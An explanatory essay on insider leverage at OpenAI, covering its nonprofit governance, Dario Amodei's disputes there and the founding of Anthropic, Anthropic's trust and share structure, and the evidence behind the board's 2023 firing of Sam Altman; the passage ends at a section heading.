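# What Anthropic's founding split and the 2023 OpenAI board crisis show about insider influence over an AI lab

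## Who held power at OpenAI, and what would insider influence mean there?

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and is one of a few labs that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. People inside the company have twice tried to change how its leaders ran it. Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, argued for several years about safety and the company's direction. He left at the end of 2020 and founded a competitor, Anthropic, with a group of colleagues in 2021. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days. Both episodes are evidence about insider leverage, which here means the ability of a lab's staff or directors to change what the lab does.

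At most companies, shareholders elect a board, and the board appoints a chief executive. At OpenAI, by contrast, the people who supplied its money, computers or labour did not hold formal authority over it, meaning the legal right to make a decision, whether or not the decision lasts.

### A charity with a company under it

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founding papers, which California's attorney general received with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), commit it to charitable purposes, forbid private gain and rule out capital stock, so it had no shareholders. The bylaws, in force from 4 January 2016, instead made the directors the corporation's "members", and only members could elect or remove a director. The board therefore chose its own successors and answered to no outsiders except the state officials who supervise charities.

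OpenAI's directors could remove one of their own without warning more easily than they could dismiss the chief executive. Acting as members, a bare majority of the directors could remove a director, with or without cause, by signing a written consent, with no meeting or notice. The board could also dismiss the chief executive without cause, but only at a meeting, with at least forty-eight hours' notice to every director, or by a written consent that every director signed. A chief executive who sat on the board could therefore block the written route by refusing to sign. But a majority could first remove the chief executive from the board without notice, and the remaining directors could then sign the dismissal if they all agreed. The rules allowed this sequence, but they don't by themselves show what the directors did in 2023.

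The 2016 text may also no longer have been in force by then. It allowed at most seven directors, and OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so the members had presumably amended at least that clause. The majority's power seems to have survived. Days after the firing, The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* described the January 2016 bylaws as the firm's own and said they let a majority add or remove directors. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, similarly concluded that a simple majority of the nonprofit board could fire the chief executive until October 2025. Schizer was an expert witness for a litigant against OpenAI, and the summary of his analysis comes from a trade newsletter, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), but nothing in the older documents contradicts him on this point.

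The charity soon needed more money than its founders had planned for. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and skilled people, and that it had created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, to raise the money. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that cap belonged to the nonprofit. The multiple for first-round investors was 100, so someone who invested $10 million, for example, could receive at most $1 billion.

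The nonprofit's board controlled this company. OpenAI's rules allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter also included a merge-and-assist clause, which promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop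 competing with it and start helping it.

The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) examined the directors' legal duties after the crisis. Directors of a nonprofit corporation owe it the usual fiduciary duties, including loyalty, but at OpenAI the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit for the partners, and the Charter declared a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. Such a duty gives directors a great deal of discretion, because no identifiable group can vote them out for misjudging it, but it also leaves them with no constituency to support them in a dispute. When OpenAI later argued for a new structure, it wrote that the old one did not allow the board to consider directly the interests of those who would finance the mission. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company became a public benefit corporation in which the charity holds 26 percent and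 appoints the directors. The founding split and the board crisis both took place under the older arrangement.

By November 2023 departures had reduced the board to six, which BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called unusually small for a company with a reported value of $80 billion. Three of the six worked at OpenAI and had helped found it: Altman; Greg Brockman, the chairman and president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's policy research group, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The independent directors needed one insider's vote for a majority of four. Three people outside the board also matter: Mira Murati, the chief technology officer; Satya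 Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft; and Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in February 2018 and later sued.

### What the lab ran on

Around the time of the 2019 restructuring, Microsoft pledged $1 billion to OpenAI and supplied it with its Azure cloud computing service, according to TechRepublic. Fortune (2023) reported that the total from Microsoft had reached $13 billion by the time of the firing, and cited Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's view that this had essentially given Microsoft implicit control. But Microsoft had no board seat, and the day before that article, Fortune (2023) had pointed out that OpenAI's investors had no say in its governance and little recourse against directors they disliked.

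Levine's phrase is too strong if it means that Microsoft could give orders, since the board fired Altman without Microsoft's consent. It is more plausible as a claim about which decisions the board could sustain. A lab that trains and serves its models on another firm's machines, largely with that firm's money, can make a decision that firm opposes, but it then needs the firm to tolerate the decision or another supplier to replace it, and OpenAI's bylaws could not secure either.

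The lab depended on its staff in much the same way. OpenAI LP had around 100 employees in March 2019 and, by Fortune's count, roughly 750 in November 2023. Only some of them were researchers who knew how to build the leading models, and such people are scarce. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, takes these companies' high salaries and fast hiring as a sign that talent is a substantial bottleneck for them. A researcher who leaves one lab can therefore expect offers from another.

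Employees' equity also gave them a personal interest in the company's valuation, and hence in who ran it. OpenAI's 2019 announcement gave "startup-like equity" as one reason for having a company, because a charity cannot offer shares to recruit people. In autumn 2023 that interest was unusually concrete because a tender offer was pending, in which investors would buy shares from employees. Employees had signed papers putting the mission ahead of their stake, but these only limited what they could claim from the company and did not oblige them to keep working for a board they had stopped trusting. Equity can also keep people from leaving. 80,000 Hours reports that some employees stay longer than they think they should because of how their pay builds up.

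### Voice, exit and the value of a seat

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Hirschman (1970) distinguished two responses to an organisation that is going wrong: exit, which is leaving, and voice, which is trying to change it from within by argument, memo, complaint or demand. Loyal members are more likely to stay and use voice. Here exit also covers a threat to leave, alone or as a group, although such a threat involves a good deal of voice because it works only if somebody hears it. Hirschman allowed for such mixtures. He thought that groups who left spectacularly were closer to voice than the emigrants who had left quietly before them.

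Exit and voice can interfere with each other. Hirschman described cases, including Nigerian railways and public schools, in which exit failed to improve the organisation while voice was "fatally weakened" because the most quality-conscious customers or the most valuable members had left. Similarly, if the employees who care most about safety at an AI lab resign first, those who remain lose their best advocates, and management may face less opposition. Hirschman also observed that most people who left Europe for America had no thought of improving what they left behind, and he contrasted these immigrants with émigrés, who keep fighting from outside. Someone who leaves a lab to start a competitor might belong in either group.

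Before choosing between voice and exit, a person has to decide whether working at the lab matters. The well-known replaceability argument holds that it matters less than it appears to, because someone similar would otherwise do the job. In the version that 80,000 Hours used in its early years, a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves fewer than 100 additional lives, because another surgeon would have performed many of them. The philosopher William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. Her slightly less efficient replacement would have saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week.

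The same calculation applies to a lab. In an invented example, a researcher would contribute 10 units of useful work and the likely replacement would contribute 8, so taking the job adds 2 units.

Nothing in that subtraction is wrong, but it counts only the work that comes with the job. People in a lab also sit in meetings, object to launches, brief directors and, if they are directors, vote. Suppose that the lab faces a decision on which the better choice is worth *D* units more than the worse one. Let *p* be the chance that it chooses better with this researcher in the seat, and *q* the chance with the replacement there. Then

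value added = (10 − 8) + (*p* − *q*) × *D*

Let *D* be 1,000, also an invented figure. If the researcher raises the chance of the better choice by one percentage point, the second term is 10, five times the first. If the improvement is a tenth of a point, the second term is 1 and the ordinary work matters more. The second term is zero if the replacement would have argued just as well, and negative if the researcher is persuasive but mistaken. The result depends on *p* − *q*, which can't be learned from a job description, but the two episodes at OpenAI are evidence about it.

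People who have thought about insider influence expect it to be small. 80,000 Hours advises that wanting to influence a frontier company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there, and that internal complaints or resignations will in many cases make no difference, or may backfire. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* is more pessimistic, arguing that one more researcher would not substantially improve the odds of a good outcome even if that person resisted the incentives inside the lab. Neither judgement is based on a measurement.

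Some early promoters of the plain subtraction have also stopped defending it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the charity 80,000 Hours apologised for presenting a misleadingly simple view, partly in defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. An employer may find nobody else at the same salary. The person who gets the offer is usually the best candidate, perhaps by a wide margin. The person who would have taken the job is free to work elsewhere, with effects of their own. *There are at least four ways of thinking about replaceability*, a forum post, adds that the replacement leaves a gap that someone less able fills, and so on, with a possible loss at each step. Even if half of a job's harm would have happened anyway, the other half can still be substantial.

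The subtraction is also limited because it covers only one person leaving while everyone else stays. We can learn very little from it about several hundred people leaving together, as nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to do in the staff letter of 20 November 2023. No employer has several hundred replacements ready at 8 units each, so a group can have a great deal of leverage even if every member of it is replaceable.

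These two episodes can show how far insiders got when they held good positions and pushed hard. They cannot give an average value for *p* − *q*, because they involved senior people in disputes bitter enough to become public, and an objection that quietly stopped a bad launch would leave much less evidence.

### Where the evidence comes from

Almost everyone who has described these events had a stake in them. Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI, and Toner, McCauley, Altman and OpenAI have all defended their own decisions. Journalists have filled in much of the story. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* lists the main works among its sources: Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist*; Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*; and a 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. These accounts rely partly on anonymous sources, and readers cannot always tell what those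 sources stood to gain.

The other large body of evidence comes from the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Musk, who by then owned a rival AI company, xAI, sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI and its leaders had betrayed its charitable mission by turning to profit. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and the depositions and three weeks of testimony put a good deal of OpenAI's internal history on record.

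On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had missed the three-year limit for bringing his claims. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* identifies the two claims as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. WMOT (2026) reported that the nine-member advisory jury was unanimous after less than two hours, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. Fortune (2026) noted that the jury did not rule on the merits. It also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, or consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival business. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

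The verdict therefore doesn't show whether the board was right to fire Altman. A ruling on the merits would not have settled that either, because the claims were about what had become of a charity, and the firing was background. The case is useful here for its sworn evidence about the two episodes. Making things up is riskier under oath than in an interview or a blog post, but witnesses can still misremember, and the lawyers chose their questions to win the dispute about the charity.

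## What did Amodei and colleagues win inside OpenAI, and what did leaving change?

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI from Google in mid-2016, and by autumn 2017 he was thinking of quitting. The fullest account of his years there is a 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima. It draws on interviews with current and former employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so its details come from people with a stake on each side. In 2017 Musk, then the lab's main funder, asked Brockman and Sutskever to list what every employee had contributed, and 10 to 20 percent of the 60 staff then lost their jobs. Amodei thought this needlessly cruel. That autumn Brockman suggested that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China.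 Amodei considered this close to treason. Colleagues discussed the idea only briefly, and he stayed.

### Promises, a charter and a project

Musk's departure in February 2018 gave Amodei a chance to bargain. Amodei and Altman agreed that employees had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever after the firings. Amodei said he would stay if those two were not in charge, and Altman accepted. Then Brockman mentioned in a meeting that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they ever thought he was doing a bad job.

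The two promises were technically compatible, since people can have the power to remove a leader without being in charge. But Amodei had wanted a lab in which Brockman and Sutskever did not have final authority, and the second promise gave that power back to them. All three men have since confirmed the understanding existed. Altman disputes that he offered it in exchange for the chief executive's job, which he says he took only because others asked him. Brockman calls it informal and says Altman volunteered it over their objections. It had no force under the bylaws.

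Amodei had more success with the charter. He has said that he began drafting it in early 2018 and argued for its most radical provision, the merge-and-assist clause, over weeks of conversations with Altman and Brockman. OpenAI adopted and published the clause.

Amodei also won a dispute over who could work on language models. The researcher Alec Radford had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, which later led to ChatGPT, and Brockman wanted to join the project. Amodei, then research director, refused, as did his sister Daniela, who led the project with Radford. When Altman looked for a compromise, she offered to step down rather than let Brockman in. Amodei then gave staff many reasons at a meeting for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him, which mortified Radford. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way. The Amodeis had leverage because they and Radford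 were doing the work.

Amodei's largest success was getting OpenAI to scale up its language models quickly. Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that he wanted to build them as fast as possible but delay their release, so that the lab would have time to make them safe. For GPT-3, he proposed using all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. Some researchers wanted to scale up more gradually, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed him, each for his own reasons, and he got the chips.

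Amodei did not get the delay in releasing GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside developers in June 2020. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* reports that he concluded that top leaders made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and release, even though he led the GPT-3 project. The release is a better test of his leverage than his request for chips, because the other leaders already wanted the chips.

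### The Microsoft veto

In spring 2019 OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's $1 billion investment. Amodei, who led the safety team, had helped pitch the deal to Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, but many on his team feared that Microsoft would add terms that would override OpenAI's ethical commitments. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the merge-and-assist clause at the top, and Altman agreed to preserve it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger.

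Amodei says Altman denied that the provision existed, even after Amodei read it aloud, until another colleague confirmed it. Altman says he doesn't remember this. The story comes largely from Amodei and from more than two hundred pages of his private notes, e-mails and memos, parts of which journalists published in 2026. He kept the notes for years under the heading "My Experience with OpenAI". They are good evidence of what he believed, but some passages were written in hindsight and all of them give only his side.

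Amodei recalled thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". The clause stayed in the charter, and a veto over mergers would still have let OpenAI stop competing with another lab or send it researchers. But OpenAI could no longer promise to join forces with, say, Google, because Microsoft, a Google competitor, would have to consent. Altman had granted Amodei's first demand, and the contract with Microsoft then took away much of its value. Further argument inside OpenAI could not remove the veto unless Microsoft also agreed.

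### Promotion and suspicion

Amodei stayed at OpenAI after the veto and asked to become vice president of research. In November 2019, Altman told the board by e-mail that Amodei would report directly to him and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Altman wrote that, in return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

The truce lasted a few months. Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. He said a senior executive had told him, so Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. According to the siblings, Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior". By March 2020 the executives were on such bad terms that Altman had them write reviews of one another.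 Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman called the criticism "tough but fair", and Daniela sent back a point-by-point rebuttal.

Hao reports that Dario Amodei and others took their concerns about Altman to individual directors before they left, but Altman kept his job. They told people around them that Altman let dissenters believe they had a say in decisions, including those on Microsoft and GPT-3, until it was too late to change them. The group had unusually good access to the board because Daniela Amodei was married to Holden Karnofsky, who was a director for part of this period.

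Sutskever has described Amodei's side of these disputes less kindly. In his 2023 memo to the independent directors, he wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting this. He testified in October 2025, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, that he did not know Amodei's conditions precisely, but felt overall that they "were not fair" and that Altman should have rejected them outright. Sutskever was hardly neutral, since he was one of the two men Amodei had not wanted in charge, still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But he had also helped to fire Altman, so he had no obvious wish to flatter Altman, and his criticism of Altman's evasiveness is close to Amodei's own.

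### Why the group left

In late 2020 a group formed around Amodei to start a company. Hao reports that its members felt they had to hurry, because the "scaling laws" some of them had worked out implied that each new generation of models would cost far more to train. A year or two later they might not have been able to afford to compete.

Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei, who had reported to the chief executive since his promotion, said he would accept nothing less than reporting directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Altman evidently did not meet these terms. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. Market companies, which he said included OpenAI, try to improve the world by building and selling products. A public-good company would do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities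 of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

To Vima reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei and "nearly a dozen other employees" were among those who left OpenAI within weeks. Anthropic has seven co-founders, according to its filings. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) lists them as the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The two figures are compatible because the first covers people who left OpenAI and the second covers only those Anthropic recognises as founders.

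Amodei says he left OpenAI because he believed its leaders were dishonest and did not hold the values they professed. He had reached the same view in his notes, where he wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." The split is usually explained as a disagreement over safety. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang published that June, he said there had been valid disagreements on safety but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He saw no point in arguing with someone "when you don't have the same vision" and don't trust them.

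This explanation serves Amodei's interests as the head of a competing company, because it casts doubt on OpenAI's product as well as its chief executive. But it also fits the sequence of events better than the Microsoft deal does. Amodei found the veto in June 2019, accepted a promotion five months later and stayed for another year. If the deal had been the decisive reason, he would probably have left sooner. As another promise that had not been kept, it would have added to his distrust without making him leave at once.

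Rivalry over power and credit mattered too. Amodei told people that Altman played down his role. He was annoyed when Brockman discussed the charter, to which Brockman had contributed less than Amodei, on a podcast. In 2018 he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama and had not told him. Hao accepts that safety was a real reason but concludes that Amodei also wanted more control over AI development so he could pursue it according to his own values.

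It's hard to separate that ambition from the distrust. Someone who thinks the chief executive breaks promises will ask for authority rather than another promise about safety. Amodei's final terms were entirely about who would make decisions and who would take part in them. Either ambition or worry would have led him to ask for these terms, so they can't show which motive was stronger. They do show that after nearly three years of bargaining with Altman, he no longer thought being heard was worth much without formal authority.

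### A second lab in the race

Leaving did not get Amodei anything he had asked OpenAI for. Altman remained chief executive, and Brockman was still chairman and president three years later. The main thing Amodei and his colleagues gained was a lab of their own. Leaving also made Amodei someone OpenAI's directors could turn to, as they briefly did in November 2023 about a possible merger.

His case for such a lab is that it can change how its competitors behave. In the Bloomberg interview he described a "race to the top" in which labs imitate work they admire, as he says Google's did when it took up interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He also said that once most of the industry follows a good practice, a lab that refuses looks bad and often adopts it grudgingly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was an attempt to set such a norm. According to the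 newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the policy more or less started a genre of such policies, and its original wording "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's abilities outrun the safeguards.

Anthropic also says it held back its first Claude model. In March 2023 it wrote that it had trained the model in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research, and that it was releasing Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. If so, Anthropic gave up a chance to start the chatbot boom. This probably delayed the boom by little more than half a year, though, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic held back another model more recently, when it was near the front of the field. Amodei told Bloomberg that the company had withheld its Mythos model from public release because of the risk of cyberattacks, and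 that this had hurt it commercially.

Critics in the AI safety community reply that the same people sped up the AI race, starting before the split. Four of the seven co-founders, including Amodei, co-wrote the January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which described how a language model improves with more data, computing power and size. Together with GPT-3, the paper showed competitors what to invest in. The founders then created another competitor, Anthropic. In a pitch to investors that leaked in April 2023, the company planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest of the day. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg, "We're very far ahead right now on model quality." Hao judges that Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI in style but hardly at all in substance.

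One defence is the replaceability argument, applied to a whole group, that somebody else would have built these systems anyway. This is weaker than it sounds for the OpenAI years, because Hao found that Google's leaders turned down a proposal to pool their computing power for one giant model and changed course only after ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, offers another defence. He argues that slower progress would have let chips pile up, so a later developer could have scaled up far more suddenly. The critics answer that buying chips early also leads manufacturers to make more of them.

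The charge seems strongest for 2019 and 2020, when Amodei's team was still at OpenAI and few others were willing to spend on this scale. By the time Anthropic released Claude, the large technology companies were already hurrying. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would presumably have kept building models there.

When Amodei and his colleagues left, they split OpenAI's talent between two labs and added a competitor. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have moved more slowly if they had stayed.

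Competition has also limited what Anthropic will do by itself. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei has acknowledged the strain. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will not slow the development of frontier models unless the rest of the industry does too. By contrast, the company's 2023 policy implied a pause. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

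### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The founders also had to decide who could overrule them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In 2023 Anthropic gave much of the power to choose those directors to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of stock. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as five trustees insulated from any financial interest in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets out the original design, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three.

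The trustees choose their own successors, much as OpenAI's nonprofit board did. But OpenAI's board governed the company directly, while the trustees only choose most of Anthropic's directors, so a vacancy can matter a great deal. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats in October 2026. Four were for the trust to fill, and one of those had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei would normally have decided an evenly split vote.

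In October 2026 Anthropic applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 26 October, divides the votes among five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | One vote per share, together at most 49.9% of the general vote |
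| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |

Investors can't outvote the founders or the trust, however many shares they buy. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most questions that go to stockholders, including the election of directors to seats that don't belong to the trust. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, their share generally follows the Class A vote.

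The trustees' power is indirect. Popular AI notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. loops found a weaker provision in the company's certificate of incorporation, which requires Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This notice would give the trust time to act through its directors.

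A board majority elected by the trust could presumably dismiss Amodei, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust by voting together. OpenAI's staff had no such vote in 2023 and had to threaten to leave.

The balance will shift toward the trust as founders leave. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share never expires. In late October the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they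 look like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. None made a career in AI safety research, so they would depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff told them in a dispute over whether a model was too dangerous to release.

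## Why did the board fire Altman, and how well does Helen Toner's account hold up?

At the start of 2023 OpenAI's board had nine directors, so a majority took five votes. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left by that summer, each for a different reason, and nobody replaced them. That left six directors, so the four who dismissed Altman in November were a majority, whereas in January they would have needed a fifth vote.

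Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered Altman's removal for "at least a year" and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He objected to the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible until directors began to leave. He gave the jury a similar timescale in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His doubts were therefore about as old as ChatGPT, and the departures explain only the timing of his decision to act.

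On 16 November 2023 Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, as Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They also removed Altman and Brockman from the board. If they used the written procedure in the bylaws, they would have had to remove the two men first.

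The next day the board announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with it (O'Brien, 2023). The board gave no examples, but Toner gave several six months later.

### What Toner said

Toner, who joined the board in 2021, said on The TED AI Show in May 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright to the directors. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes her as saying that Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation", but that all four directors eventually concluded they couldn't believe what he told them.

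Toner argues that the incidents together justified dismissing Altman, even if no single one did. Her argument holds only if they happened roughly as she described them and Altman was responsible for enough of them.

She also rejected two popular theories about the firing. She told the podcast that no technical breakthrough had frightened the board, and in 2023 she had written that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Fortune, 2023). In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz also argues that the story that Altman was fired in a plot over safety is false, and that Altman's allies did much to spread it. He relies partly on anonymous sources and has defended the board since the week of the firing.

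### ChatGPT and the startup fund

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in the podcast. She repeated this under oath in testimony the jury in *Musk v. Altman* saw in May 2026. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that she wasn't surprised at the time because she was used to the board not being well informed. She took it as a sign that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee him.

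Zilis, who was still a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. She has children with Musk and is a friendly witness for him, and Robertson and colleagues noticed that her answers on the stand often differed slightly from her deposition. But she and Toner agree on this point, and Altman hasn't denied it.

Altman's defence is that ChatGPT's launch did not look important beforehand. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a forum post that goes through her claims one by one, notes that developers had been able to use the underlying model since March 2022 and that OpenAI expected little from the chatbot. Not telling the board would be misconduct if it had asked to hear about launches like this in advance, but nobody has published such a request. Zilis's testimony matters more for what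 came later, because if the directors complained about ChatGPT, Altman knew from then on that they wanted to be kept informed.

Toner complains that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and did not tell the board, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI launched the fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies. Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which draws on Keach Hagey's book, reports that a director learned by chance in summer 2023 that money from the fund was not going to the investors the board expected. The directors then took months to find out that Altman owned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the same book excerpt, puts the fund's size at $175 million.

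Altman did own the fund. OpenAI has said it put the fund in his name because that was the quickest way to start, that the arrangement was always temporary and that he had no personal investment in it. He gave up the fund in 2024. Even if this is true, the directors had good reason to want to know about his ownership, because the rule that kept directors with a stake out of some votes could work only if the board knew who had one. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, later pressed Altman about a related omission. Altman had told a Senate committee in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning an indirect interest.

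### The safety reviews

Toner's most serious charge in the podcast was that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that this made it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes worked. She gave no examples, but reporters and witnesses have since described three incidents relevant to the charge. All three involve the deployment safety board, which included Microsoft representatives and reviewed risky models and features before release.

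According to Hagey, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. This is the closest match to her claim, because it is a specific statement to the board that somebody could check against the panel's records. Nobody has published those records, and because Toner herself made the discovery, the story gives her little independent support.

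Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India before the panel had approved it. According to Windows Central's summary of Hagey's reporting for The Wall Street Journal, an independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting where Altman had not mentioned it. Because Microsoft ran the test, the complaint against Altman is that he did not tell the board, which holds only if he knew about the test by the time of the meeting.

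The evidence is better for the third incident, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, because Murati described it under oath. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the panel. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that what he said and what Altman said "were not the same thing". She then made sure that the panel reviewed the model. When asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

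Molo gave a different account in court, contending that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely said that none was required (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Schizer, Musk's expert witness, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Molo had asked Schizer to assume that this account was true, and Murati contradicted part of it by testifying that the review took place.

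Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her some reason to make Altman look bad. But she wanted him back in November 2023 and criticised the way the board had fired him, so she is not an obvious ally of Toner's. Her evidence is persuasive about what Altman told her, but Toner's claim was about what he told the board. A chief executive who misleads a subordinate about a review hasn't necessarily misled the directors, though Murati's evidence does make the story about the three GPT-4 features easier to believe.

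Toner's own testimony helps Altman a little. She said the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which implies they were more slapdash earlier. If that made it hard to tell what the panel had approved, Altman could have been wrong about the features without lying.

### The paper and the attempt to remove Toner

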